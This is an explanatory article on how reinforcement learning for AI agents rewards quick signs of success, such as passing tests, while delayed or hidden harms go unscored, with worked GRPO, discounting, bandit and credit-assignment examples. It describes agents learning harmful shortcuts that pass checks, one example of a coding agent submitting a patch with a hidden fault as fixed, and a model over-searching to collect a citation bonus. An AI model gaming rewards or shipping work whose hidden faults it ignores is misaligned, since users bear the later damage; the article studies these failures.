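# Early signs of success and late signs of harm in the training of AI agents

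## What are the two signals, and why does their timing matter?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to train AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so they can carry out tasks with many steps, such as repairing software. Training needs many scores, so it relies on scores that arrive quickly. Evidence that an agent's work did harm often takes much longer to arrive, and this difference in timing affects what agents learn.

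For example, a coding agent receives a bug report about a function that mishandles empty lists. The agent overlooks that detail, fixes how the function handles ordinary lists, writes a test using an ordinary list, sees it pass, and reports the bug as fixed. The training system then runs its own tests, which also contain no empty list, and gives full reward. Some weeks later, a user supplies an empty list and the program fails. By then the training run has long finished with that attempt, and nothing connects the failure to it.

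Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, use the first half of this story to explain how a patch and the agent's own test can share a blind spot. They also report a real case from Django, a web framework. The repair agent's first patch checked the type of an argument only if Python counted the argument as true. Python counts an empty list as false, so an empty list skipped the check. A separate agent had written a test without seeing the patch. The patch failed that test, and a small change to the condition fixed the fault before the repair agent submitted its work. So the lateness in the first story depends only partly on the bug itself, and also on when somebody runs the right check.

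The passing test is a reassurance signal: a score or reaction that indicates things are going well and arrives soon after the action. A user's thumbs-up is another. The failure weeks later is a damage signal: evidence that an action did harm, which arrives late, rarely, or only if someone looks. These are labels of convenience and not established terms. (The agent's message that the bug was fixed was mistaken, but it was no overclaim, meaning a report that the agent's own record contradicts. The record did show a passing test.)

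Bad news sometimes comes early and good news late. A compiler error, for example, can reveal a fault within a second. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used a language model to label more than half a million rounds of conversation between senior engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the rounds carried negative feedback, only 3.5% carried positive feedback, and the rest were neutral. Users evidently complain quickly about faults they can see, so the difficulty is with faults they cannot see yet.

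### Delay, rarity and the need to look

Damage signals tend to be slow, infrequent and easy to miss, but these are separate problems, and a failure can have one without the others. If an agent installs a security certificate that expires after ninety days, with nothing in place to renew it, the failure comes late, but it is certain and everybody notices. A function that crashes on one input in ten thousand may crash within the hour, so testing more inputs is a better way to find the bug than waiting. A password that an agent writes into a log file is exposed immediately, every time, but nobody finds out until somebody reads the log.

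In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 pull requests (proposed code changes) that coding agents had written and projects had accepted, and looked for later changes that repaired them. Within 30 days, 4.5% had a verified fix, and half of those fixes came in the first week. These figures give a rough idea of how rarely and how late faults come to light. But they include only faults that someone noticed and repaired within the 30 days, and the paper cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review. The true fault rate could therefore be much higher. The pull requests also date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they describe agents that are now old.

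In much training, the damage signal never arrives. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes how Amazon trains coding agents. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a software project. When it stops, the trainer extracts the patch, applies it in a separate sandbox, runs the tests, sends the reward to the learning algorithm and releases both sandboxes. Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. No user runs the patched program, so no user supplies the empty list. The damage happens only later, when the trained agent writes the same kind of patch in real work.

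### Late is different from wrong

A reward can also mislead because it measures the wrong thing. Some of the training tasks that the Qwen Team examined had tests with typing errors in the expected output. An agent that spells the word correctly fails such a test no matter when it is run. The Qwen Team argues more broadly that every automatic check is a proxy for what people want. A proxy reward is a score that is easy to compute and stands in for the real goal.

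Delay is a separate difficulty. The standard may be right (does the software work for the people who use it?) and the facts needed to apply it may well emerge, but training requires a score before then. A rough way to tell the two difficulties apart is to ask whether the same judge, applying the same standard, would give a different score a month later. The score would stay the same for the misspelt test but change for the expiring certificate. The empty-list bug falls between the two, since a better test would have caught it on the first day, but without that test it was found only later.

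### How a score becomes behaviour

A rollout is the model's complete attempt at a task during training. Rollouts can be long for agents. Tao and colleagues allow up to 200 turns of commands and edits for the initial repair. The reward comes once, at the end of the rollout.

Most current methods then apply a policy gradient, where the "policy" is the model's current way of choosing what to do. For each token (a word or part of a word) the model wrote, the algorithm computes which change to the model's weights would make that token more likely in that context. It moves the weights in that direction if the rollout scored higher than a baseline and in the opposite direction if it scored lower. The size of the change depends on the advantage, which is the rollout's score minus the baseline. In its simplest form, the update is the sum over tokens of advantage × gradient of log(probability of the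 token).

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same task. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage then depends entirely on how one attempt compares with the others in its group. Groups of four to eight attempts are typical for agents, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), because each long rollout takes a lot of compute.

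Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the empty-list bug. Two pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and six fail and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failing attempt has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Suppose also that one of the passing patches contains the hidden fault. The table compares what training does with what it would do if it could take the later failure into account.

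| Rollout | Reward when the tests finish | Advantage | Reward if the later failure counted | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound patch | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.875 |
| Patch with the hidden fault | 1 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Each of the six failures | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |

Training on the information available when the tests finish reinforces the faulty patch exactly as strongly as the sound one, whereas training on the later information would discourage the faulty patch. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the careless edit, the narrow test and the closing message that the bug is fixed all become more likely. Working out which earlier actions were responsible for a later result is called credit assignment, and no method can do this for a failure that hasn't been reported.

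The original formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For k passes among G rollouts, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G. Here it is 0.433, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division distorts training by giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates this with a group that splits seven to one. A lone failure in that group has an advantage of −0.875 without the division and −2.65 with it. Tao and colleagues subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation.

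If all eight rollouts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if half the patches hide a fault. Trainers dislike such groups because they waste computation. *SETA* (2026) reduces their number by rewarding partial progress. Its reward is the fraction of tests passed, plus 0.2 if all of them pass. This raised the share of tasks with useful differences in reward from 49% to 86%. The reward is a finer reassurance signal, but it still doesn't measure what happens after the tests.

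Many tasks have no tests. For these, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes its two stages. First, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which response a person would prefer. In the usual version, the predicted chance that response A beats response B is 1/(1 + e^−(score A − score B)), which depends only on the difference between their scores. A two-point lead means an 88% chance. Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model can learn only from what the raters knew when they chose, so if they chose before anyone had acted on the advice, its scores contain no direct evidence of how the advice turned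 out. One way to try to fix this is hindsight feedback, a rating given after the evaluator has seen real or simulated consequences.

### Two horizons

"Long-term training" can refer to either of two quantities. The evaluation horizon is how long an evaluator follows an action's consequences before giving a score. The optimization horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards training credits to an action.

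In the coding case the optimization horizon is long. The agent's very first command shares in a reward that may arrive 200 turns later. But the evaluation stops when the tests finish, shortly after the last edit. A developer could set tasks of 2,000 turns, and the agent would learn to plan across all of them, while the user with the empty list stayed just as far out of sight. The reverse can happen too. Imagine that a chatbot gives one piece of travel advice and the traveller rates it a month later, after the trip. The evaluation horizon is a month, yet training can treat the reply as a single step with a single reward. (Many algorithms also give less weight to distant rewards, a practice called discounting, which shortens the optimization horizon and leaves the evaluation horizon alone.)

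*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. It notes that reinforcement learning over many turns of conversation generally extends the optimization horizon, but it focuses on what happens after the user leaves the chat and acts.

### "Alignment myopia"

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use "alignment myopia" to describe the reliance on immediate ratings, a narrow focus on what users prefer in the moment with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They find in current practice an assumption that momentary preference is a reliable guide to lasting benefit. A reply that saves effort or offers comfort tends to rate well, but if similar replies weaken a person's skills or friendships over months, no single rating will reflect that harm. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists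 in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. When researchers do produce such evidence, it generally appears after developers have built the model, and it rarely shapes the objectives or the training data. The paper synthesises other people's findings and does not show that training on short-term ratings caused the harms it lists. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to particular model behaviours.

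*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar diagnosis without using the term. It argues that long-run outcomes are delayed and hard to observe at scale, so training relies instead on plentiful signals such as engagement and perceived helpfulness. It calls for providers to offer at least one opt-in mode that developers optimize and evaluate for long-term well-being. Its least demanding proposal still optimizes one turn at a time. Developers would check that features psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from endorsement, predict later outcomes, and then score each reply on those features. *Position* regards immediate preference as a reasonable objective for coding, but the empty-list case suggests that it isn't always.

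Anderson and colleagues also address the objection that long-term measurement is too noisy and too intrusive to train on. They reply that measurement should be minimal and voluntary, and that current proxies already influence long-run outcomes without anyone auditing them. This reply addresses the privacy concern better than the concern about noise.

There is still little direct evidence that people change their minds after acting. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had eight people rate chatbot conversations at the time and again an average of 44 hours later, when a related email prompted them to reconsider. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 pairs of ratings and rose in 8. This fits the argument, but most of the conversations were about homework. Trust was also the only one of five measures to show a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction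 for testing five measures at once.

Denton and colleagues also warn that evaluating a system over a longer period can still mean measuring the wrong thing. Their example is recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on social media and video sites. Platforms learned that clicks were a poor guide to what users valued and began to optimize for long-term value, but they mostly measured it as continued use of the platform.

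## How do delay and rarity change what an agent learns?

Suppose an agent can take a shortcut that earns 1 point immediately but carries a 5% chance of losing 30 points later. The average later loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points, so the shortcut is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points. Doing the job carefully earns 0 points with no risk, so it is better by half a point. The numbers are invented, although 5% is close to the 4.5% fix rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found.

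An agent with complete and prompt information would learn to avoid the shortcut. Discounting, rarity and an early cut-off can each make the shortcut look good, but they do so for different reasons and have different remedies.

### Discounting

Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow an action. The discounted return gives later rewards less weight. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, define it as

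G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. If γ is below 1, the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), and this sum serves as a rough measure of how far ahead the algorithm looks, called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps. It has no sharp edge: a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and a reward 229 steps away keeps 10%.

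If the shortcut's loss comes 100 steps after its gain and γ = 0.99, the shortcut appears to be worth 1 − 1.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about +0.45. Its apparent value becomes positive once the weight on the loss drops below two thirds, which at γ = 0.99 happens when the delay is longer than 40 steps.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Apparent value, loss 100 steps later | Delay beyond which the shortcut looks good |
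|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | +1.00 | about 4 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | +0.45 | about 40 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | −0.36 | about 405 steps |
| 1 | no limit | −0.50 | never |

More data can't correct this. An agent could observe every loss over millions of attempts and still settle on the shortcut, because the discount has changed the goal and the shortcut has the higher discounted return.

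In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls this "misalignment by discounting". In one small example, the better of two routes changes when the discount factor γ crosses 0.5. Another example is self-driving software, which often makes a decision every tenth of a second. With γ = 0.99, an event one minute ahead has almost no effect on the car's decisions, even though 0.99 seems high.

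Knox distinguishes between the discount factor as part of the problem, where it defines which behaviour counts as best, and as a setting of the learning algorithm. Researchers often lower the algorithm's discount factor because this makes learning more stable, but it also moves the algorithm's target away from the real one. Tasks that never end seem to need some discounting in their definition, since otherwise the return could be infinite. For tasks that do end, Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the definition, partly because people do not discount exponentially over time when they judge outcomes.

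Most training of language models already follows this advice. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks set γ = 1, and that many give a single reward at the end. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the agent version, in which only the last token the agent writes receives the reward and every earlier token receives zero. With γ = 1, the full reward counts towards the return of the first action.

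If one final score includes both the shortcut's gain of 1 and its loss of 30, a discount shrinks both by the same factor, so it would not reverse the sign of the shortcut's net reward either. It would shrink the reward more for successful rollouts that take more steps.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in agents that carry out tasks across simulated phone and web applications, using a method that gives credit turn by turn. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 1, which removes the discount, increased the share of tasks completed by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points in models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. With the discount, the two smaller models produced rollouts 9% and 20% shorter than models trained with ordinary GRPO, and the lost accuracy was mostly on medium and hard tasks. The paper calls this effect a "length tax". It did not examine checking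 steps separately, but a turn spent looking for hidden damage incurs the same penalty for length, with no offsetting gain unless it changes the final score.

Some methods for training agents still discount later rewards. GiGPO, one of the methods Ma and colleagues compared with their own, uses a discount factor of 0.95 by default. With most other methods, a shortcut looks good for reasons other than discounting.

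### Rare harm in small groups

If γ is 1 and every loss arrives before the trainer computes the score, delay has no effect. Suppose eight rollouts all take the shortcut, each with a 5% chance of a loss. The chance that none of them suffers a loss is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. In that case, all eight score 1, and the model learns nothing from them because their scores are equal.

The other 34% of groups are less useful than they seem. Typically one rollout suffers the loss and scores −29, while the other seven score 1. The mean is −2.75, so the unlucky rollout has an advantage of −26.25 and the others have +3.75 each. Because these advantages add up to zero and all eight rollouts took the shortcut, the pushes for and against it roughly cancel. They cancel exactly if all eight reached it through the same text. The update instead discourages whatever was peculiar to the unlucky rollout, such as the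 order in which it opened the files. The model can learn to avoid the shortcut only if some rollouts in the group do the job carefully.

Suppose, then, that four rollouts take the shortcut and four are careful. In 81% of such groups no loss occurs, and each shortcut gets an advantage of +0.5 while each careful attempt gets −0.5. In most of the remaining groups there is one loss. The four shortcuts then have a combined advantage of −13, compared with +2 in a group without a loss. Over very many groups the combined advantage averages −1, which is the right direction. Rarity alone therefore doesn't bias this simple form of training. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, limits how hard a rare penalty can push.)

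But four updates out of five still reinforce the shortcut, and a training run has a limited number of updates. Ten such groups in a row will contain no loss about one time in eight. Each of those groups makes the shortcut a little more common and careful attempts a little rarer. If the careful attempts disappear before the first loss arrives, there is no longer a comparison that could correct the model.

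Rarer harms are much harder to catch. It takes about 3/r attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm at least once, where r is the harm's rate per attempt.

| Chance of harm per attempt | Groups of eight with no harm | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 59 |
| 1% | 92% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

These are attempts at the same kind of shortcut, and each may be a long rollout that takes a lot of compute. Even after the harm has appeared once, training must still connect it to the action that caused it.

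That connection is weak when every token in a rollout shares one advantage. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that this works tolerably for short answers. But agents commonly take from 10 to more than 100 turns, and in one software-repair setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A wrong tool call on the third turn then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. If the shortcut occupied 200 of those 131,000 tokens, more than 99% of the penalized tokens would have had nothing to do with the loss.

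In principle, repeated rollouts can separate the shortcut from the harmless steps. Harmless steps also occur in rollouts that go well, so their penalties and rewards balance over time, while the shortcut keeps appearing in rollouts that go badly. But this takes many observed losses, and a rare harm produces few. Methods that redistribute credit among the steps try to speed up this process.

### When the episode ends before the harm

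An episode is the stretch of activity that a trainer scores, usually one rollout for a language-model agent. Suppose the loss comes 100 steps after the shortcut but the episode ends after 50. Training then records a gain of 1 every time and counts the loss as zero. Using larger groups or setting γ to 1 doesn't help.

If the delay varies, only some of the losses arrive before the end. The shortcut's apparent value is then 1 − 1.5 × the fraction that do, so it looks bad only if more than two thirds of the losses arrive in time. Discounting has the same threshold because it also multiplies the average loss of 1.5 points by a number below 1. But discounting gives late losses less weight, whereas here they never enter the data.

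Researchers have a partial remedy, which depends on whether an episode was terminated or truncated. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, defines termination as the end of the task, after which no more rewards can follow, and truncation as running out of time on a task that could have continued. In a racing game, an agent whose episode terminates after a set number of laps should drive for exactly that distance, while an agent whose episode is truncated should drive as if the race were going on. After a truncation, the algorithm therefore adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this correction, called partial-episode bootstrapping, on simulated walking and pushing tasks.

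In the shortcut example, an estimate of −1.5 at the moment of cut-off would restore the correct total of −0.5. But if every rollout stops before the loss, no rollout contains the information needed for an accurate estimate. Many methods for language models also make no such estimate. Yang and colleagues find that most current work uses methods without a critic, the part of a learning system that predicts future rewards. *Hista and Numca* (2026) aims to estimate the value of unfinished text, but it defines an episode as terminal when it reaches the maximum length, just as when the model finishes by itself.

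The remedy is also limited to episodes that run out of time. In the setup that Ma and colleagues use, an attempt can also end because the model declares the task complete, and the software treats this as a proper ending with nothing left to come. A coding agent that submits the patch with the empty-list fault ends its episode this way, so no correction for truncation would apply, even though the patch has not yet affected users.

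### Late news and missing news

Theorists use bandit problems to study how much a delay harms learning when a loss does eventually reach the learner. In these problems, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options without knowing their average rewards. Theorists measure its performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that delay alone does limited damage when each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution. The paper's method queues the incoming results for each option and feeds them to an ordinary learning algorithm. The order of the results doesn't matter, because an old result is as informative as a new one. While the algorithm waits for a result from an option, the learner keeps choosing that option, and these waiting periods are the only source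 of extra regret. For each option, the extra regret is at most the largest number of results outstanding at once, multiplied by how much worse that option is than the best one.

For the shortcut, the delay therefore causes a small, fixed loss. The shortcut earns an average of 0.5 points less per use than careful work. If each result arrives 100 steps late, at most 100 results can be outstanding at once, so the agent loses at most 50 extra points on average over the whole run, whether it lasts ten thousand steps or ten million.

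Delay increases regret more if the rewards can change arbitrarily from one round to the next. For that case, Joulani and colleagues prove a bound in which the delay multiplies the regret. For a typical algorithm, whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, a constant delay of 100 steps makes the bound about ten times larger. They did not prove that the increases in regret were unavoidable in bandit problems.

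The reassuring result for fixed distributions assumes that how long a result takes to arrive has nothing to do with whether it is good or bad. Damage signals violate this assumption, since the test passes today and the crash comes next month. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. If good results arrive sooner than bad ones, the average of the results received so far is too high. The bias can also be upward for one option and downward for another, which can make the worse option look better.

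In one simulation, algorithms chose among three options over 60,000 rounds. Successes from the best option and failures from the other two arrived 5,000 rounds late. A standard algorithm called UCB, which chooses whichever option has the highest plausible average, favoured the worse options at first and never made up the loss. Another standard algorithm, successive elimination, tries all the options equally and drops any that look clearly inferior. It permanently dropped the best option, so its losses kept growing for as long as it ran.

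Lancewicki and colleagues also worked out how long a learner has to wait in each case. If delay is unrelated to reward, the reward lost to delay depends on the median delay. The learner would still do well if half of the results never arrived, because the other half would be a fair sample. If delay depends on reward, their guarantee depends on the time by which nearly all the results have arrived. The missing share must be no more than a quarter of the gap between the best option and its rival. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between careful work and the shortcut is only 1/60, so their method would need 99.6% of the results. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. With this gap, there are problems where the lost reward grows with the time it takes about 97% of the results to arrive.

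This is why it matters whether a bad result is late or missing. If a learner keeps track of which results are still pending, it can wait for them, and the delay does only limited harm. But if it records a missing result as a success, its average will be wrong, and collecting more results of the same kind will only make it more confident in that average.

In the worst case, bad outcomes are never reported. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, constructs bandit problems that differ only in which option's unreported outcomes were good. The reports a learner could receive are the same in every version, so any method must do badly in at least one, with losses that grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This happens when the unreported share is as large as the gap between the options. Han shows that learning is possible if the share stays below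 the gap by a fixed margin, even if no outcome from the best option is ever reported.

To do this, Han's method fills in every missing result with the highest possible reward. Standard training does something similar when it gives full marks to a patch whose faults have not yet appeared. If an inferior option's successes go unreported, filling them in as successes causes no error, and Han shows that the method still works when all of them are hidden, provided that the failures arrive within a limited time. With damage signals, however, the failures stay hidden, so filling them in as successes does cause errors.

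*Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) reports a similar divide for problems in which the options share features, so a result for one option gives information about the others. In these problems, delay unrelated to the loss causes little extra difficulty, but delay that depends on the loss severely limits what a learner can do with partial results. Language models also generalise from one situation to similar ones, so this setting may be closer to theirs, though it is still far simpler.

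An agent can sometimes learn from the fact that nothing has happened yet. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (2024) considers problems in which the reward or cost is itself a length of time. If the goal is for a program to run as long as possible before crashing, every hour without a crash raises its minimum possible score. A shortcut with a 5% chance of harm offers no such steady evidence, because after a month without harm, the shortcut may have been safe or the harm may still be coming.

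Online advertisers have dealt with this ambiguity for years. They learn within seconds whether somebody clicked, but *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) points out that the click is usually only a proxy for a sale that may follow hours or days later. In advertising, the delayed outcome is success rather than harm, so silence looks like failure. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that systems which count every case as a failure until a success arrives tend to underestimate the success rate. An agent trainer who counts every case as a success until harm appears makes the opposite error and underestimates the harm.

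In a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) found that just under 59% of sales and other desired responses came within the first day and the rest were spread over a long period. Waiting 30 days before training on each case avoids the bias but leaves the model badly out of date. If the shortcut's losses followed the same schedule and a trainer scored it after one day, it would appear to be worth 1 − 0.587 × 1.5, or about +0.12, which still has the wrong sign.

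Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) describes a way to learn from sales that could come up to a month after the advertisement appeared. Chapelle trained a second model to predict the delay. The system can then count a case as a failure if the customer has not bought anything within the predicted delay, and leave it out if it is too early to tell.

The same reasoning would work for the shortcut. Of 1,000 shortcuts, 50 will eventually cause a loss. On the Criteo schedule, about 29 of these losses appear within one day. Of the other 971 cases, about 21 will still go wrong. A trainer who knew the usual delays could assign each of those 971 cases a 2% chance of loss instead of zero, which would return the shortcut's estimated value to about −0.5.

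However, the trainer can learn the usual delays only by following some cases to the end. Advertisers can do this because they can match a later sale to the earlier click. Training like Amazon's ends with the tests, so the trainer can't match a later failure to a rollout and has no delays from which to build such a model.

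## Do frequent step-by-step rewards solve the problem or add to it?

Even if the harm from the shortcut appears before the trainer computes the score, the trainer still has to trace it to perhaps 200 tokens in a rollout of 131,000. Some methods do this by dividing the final result among the earlier steps. Others give extra rewards during the rollout for steps that look like progress. Unlike dividing the final result, giving extra rewards adds a new judgment about what is good, and that judgment can be wrong.

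Zhang surveys 69 papers on this problem from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose credit-assignment methods for language models. The survey sorts them by the unit that receives credit, from a single token to a whole agent, and by how they calculate that credit.

### Dividing up the final result

Temporal-difference learning trains a critic, V, to predict the reward still to come from each state. After every step, the algorithm computes

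δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the reward for that step. A negative δ means the step turned out worse than the critic expected, so the algorithm lowers its estimate for the current state. In the simplest version, a loss at step 100 first lowers the estimate for the state just before it, then for the one before that, and so on over many rollouts until the low estimate reaches the state right after the shortcut.

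By then the critic has learned that an average loss of 1.5 points follows the shortcut. With γ = 1 and careful work worth 0, the shortcut's δ is 1 − 1.5 − 0 = −0.5. The agent is now penalized as soon as it takes the shortcut, even in the 95% of attempts where nothing goes wrong. A common refinement, generalized advantage estimation, also adds the later δs, shrinking each by a further factor of γλ per step. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the estimate relies less on the critic's forecasts and more on what happened. AgentPRM trains a critic for agents in this way. Zhang reports that it used data eight times more efficiently than a method that judges each step by running fresh attempts to the end.

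RUDDER (2019) introduced the related idea of return decomposition. A network takes the rollout up to each step and predicts the final return, and each step's credit is the change in that prediction. If the prediction falls from 0 to −0.5 when the agent takes the shortcut, the shortcut's credit is −0.5. The network learns from complete rollouts, so the penalty does not have to be passed back one step at a time. SPA-RL, a more recent method for language-model agents, uses a small network to estimate progress from 0 to 1 and credits each step with the increase.

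Hindsight credit assignment compares how often the agent takes an action overall with how often it took that action in rollouts that ended the same way. If the agent takes the shortcut in half of all rollouts but in every rollout that suffers the loss, the method assigns blame to the shortcut. It assigns none to opening a file, which is equally common in both groups. HCAPO (2026) adapts this for language models by having a model read the finished rollout and describe how each turn might have gone differently. Zhang cautions that these alternatives are only the model's guesses, and that knowing how a rollout ended does not distinguish a bad decision from bad luck.

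Other methods apply advantages to individual turns. GiGPO finds turns in different rollouts where the agent faced the same situation, then compares the results of the actions it took next. Turn-PPO treats each complete response as one action with its own advantage. CARL updates the model only at the turns where it was least certain what to do. In the tests that Zhang cites, CARL matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates.

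In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent picks which of its own turns were important. When a search agent's context fills up, the agent writes a summary to replace the history and cites the turns that supplied key evidence. The trainer then looks for matching turns in other attempts at the same question, such as searches that returned mostly the same documents. A turn's advantage is the whole attempt's advantage multiplied by a weight that depends on which other attempts cited a matching turn.

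| Rollouts that cite a matching turn | Weight if this rollout succeeded | Weight if this rollout failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least two successes, no failures | Largest boost | Does not arise |
| Both successes and failures | 1 (no boost) | 1 |
| At least two failures, no successes | Does not arise | Extra penalty |
| Only this rollout | Ordinary boost | 1 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard research questions, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 47.0% correctly, compared with 33.3% for GRPO and 41.4% for the best rival method. An 8-billion-parameter model answered 40.6% correctly, compared with 27.7% for GRPO and 32.1% for the best rival. The test set had only 83 questions, but Yin and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three random seeds. When they removed the extra penalty for repeated failures, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 26.5%, below plain GRPO.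 It searched excessively and did not learn to commit to an answer, probably because it was optimizing for the boost for cited turns.

The most direct way to estimate a step's value is to save the state before it, restart from there many times, and compare the average results with and without the step. VinePPO does this for mathematical reasoning, where restarting only means generating more text from the same point. For an agent, the trainer must also restore the files, databases and anything else the agent can affect. Zhang proves that such comparisons give an unbiased estimate of the step's effect if both sets of runs start from the same restored state and continue under the same rules. With only a text log that omits something relevant about the environment, it can be impossible to tell even whether a step helped or hurt.

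Restarting takes a lot of computation when harm is rare. The shortcut is worse than careful work by 0.5 points on average, but its results have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so reducing the standard error to half the gap would take roughly 680 restarts with the shortcut. Each restart would also have to run long enough for the loss to appear.

All these methods depend on the final result being right. In the empty-list case, a critic trained on test results would raise its forecast when the agent's narrow test passed, since that usually leads to full reward. More precise credit assignment would then reinforce the narrow test more strongly than GRPO does, because GRPO spreads the credit over the whole rollout.

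### Why trainers add rewards along the way

Long tasks can leave a trainer with no successes to learn from. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)^G. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Tev* that this wastes 66% of groups of eight when p is 5%, and 92% when p is 1%. The same arithmetic makes rare harms hard to observe. In their example of a group with no successes, eight agents tried to rebuild a damaged sales database. Two submitted incomplete work, five ran out of context, and one finished the database but never submitted it. All eight got zero when scored only on accepted submissions.

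In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much intermediate rewards can help. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition mathematics problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%. When another model also awarded partial credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, the success rate reached 92.2%. Some successful solutions took a different route from the reference solution. This is strong evidence that a good intermediate reward can teach something that a final reward cannot, although the researchers could tailor the reward to one problem whose solution they already knew.

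An intermediate reward is an early sign of success, given before anyone knows how the task will end. Adding more of these rewards gives the agent more to learn from, but it doesn't make later harm any easier to detect.

### Rewards that cancel out

In a well-known experiment from 1998, researchers rewarded an agent for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward each time it headed the right way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Choose any function Φ (phi), called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, add

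F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. The theorem states that this leaves the set of best policies unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards over three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ cancel, and the same happens to the intermediate terms for any number of steps. If the potential of every final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change its starting state, so every course of action gets the same total bonus. With γ = 1, riding in a circle earns no net bonus, because the agent loses on one part of the circle whatever it gains on the rest.

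The guarantee holds even if the potential is completely wrong. It also holds if the potential changes during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which stresses that final states must have zero potential when episodes have a finite length. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the extra reward has the same effect as giving the learner different initial estimates. A bad potential can therefore slow learning, as a bad first guess would, but it does not change the goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of extra reward may make an inferior policy look best.

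A potential-based bonus is guaranteed not to change which policy is best under the trainer's original reward. If that reward omits the later loss, the shortcut was already the best policy and remains so with the bonus.

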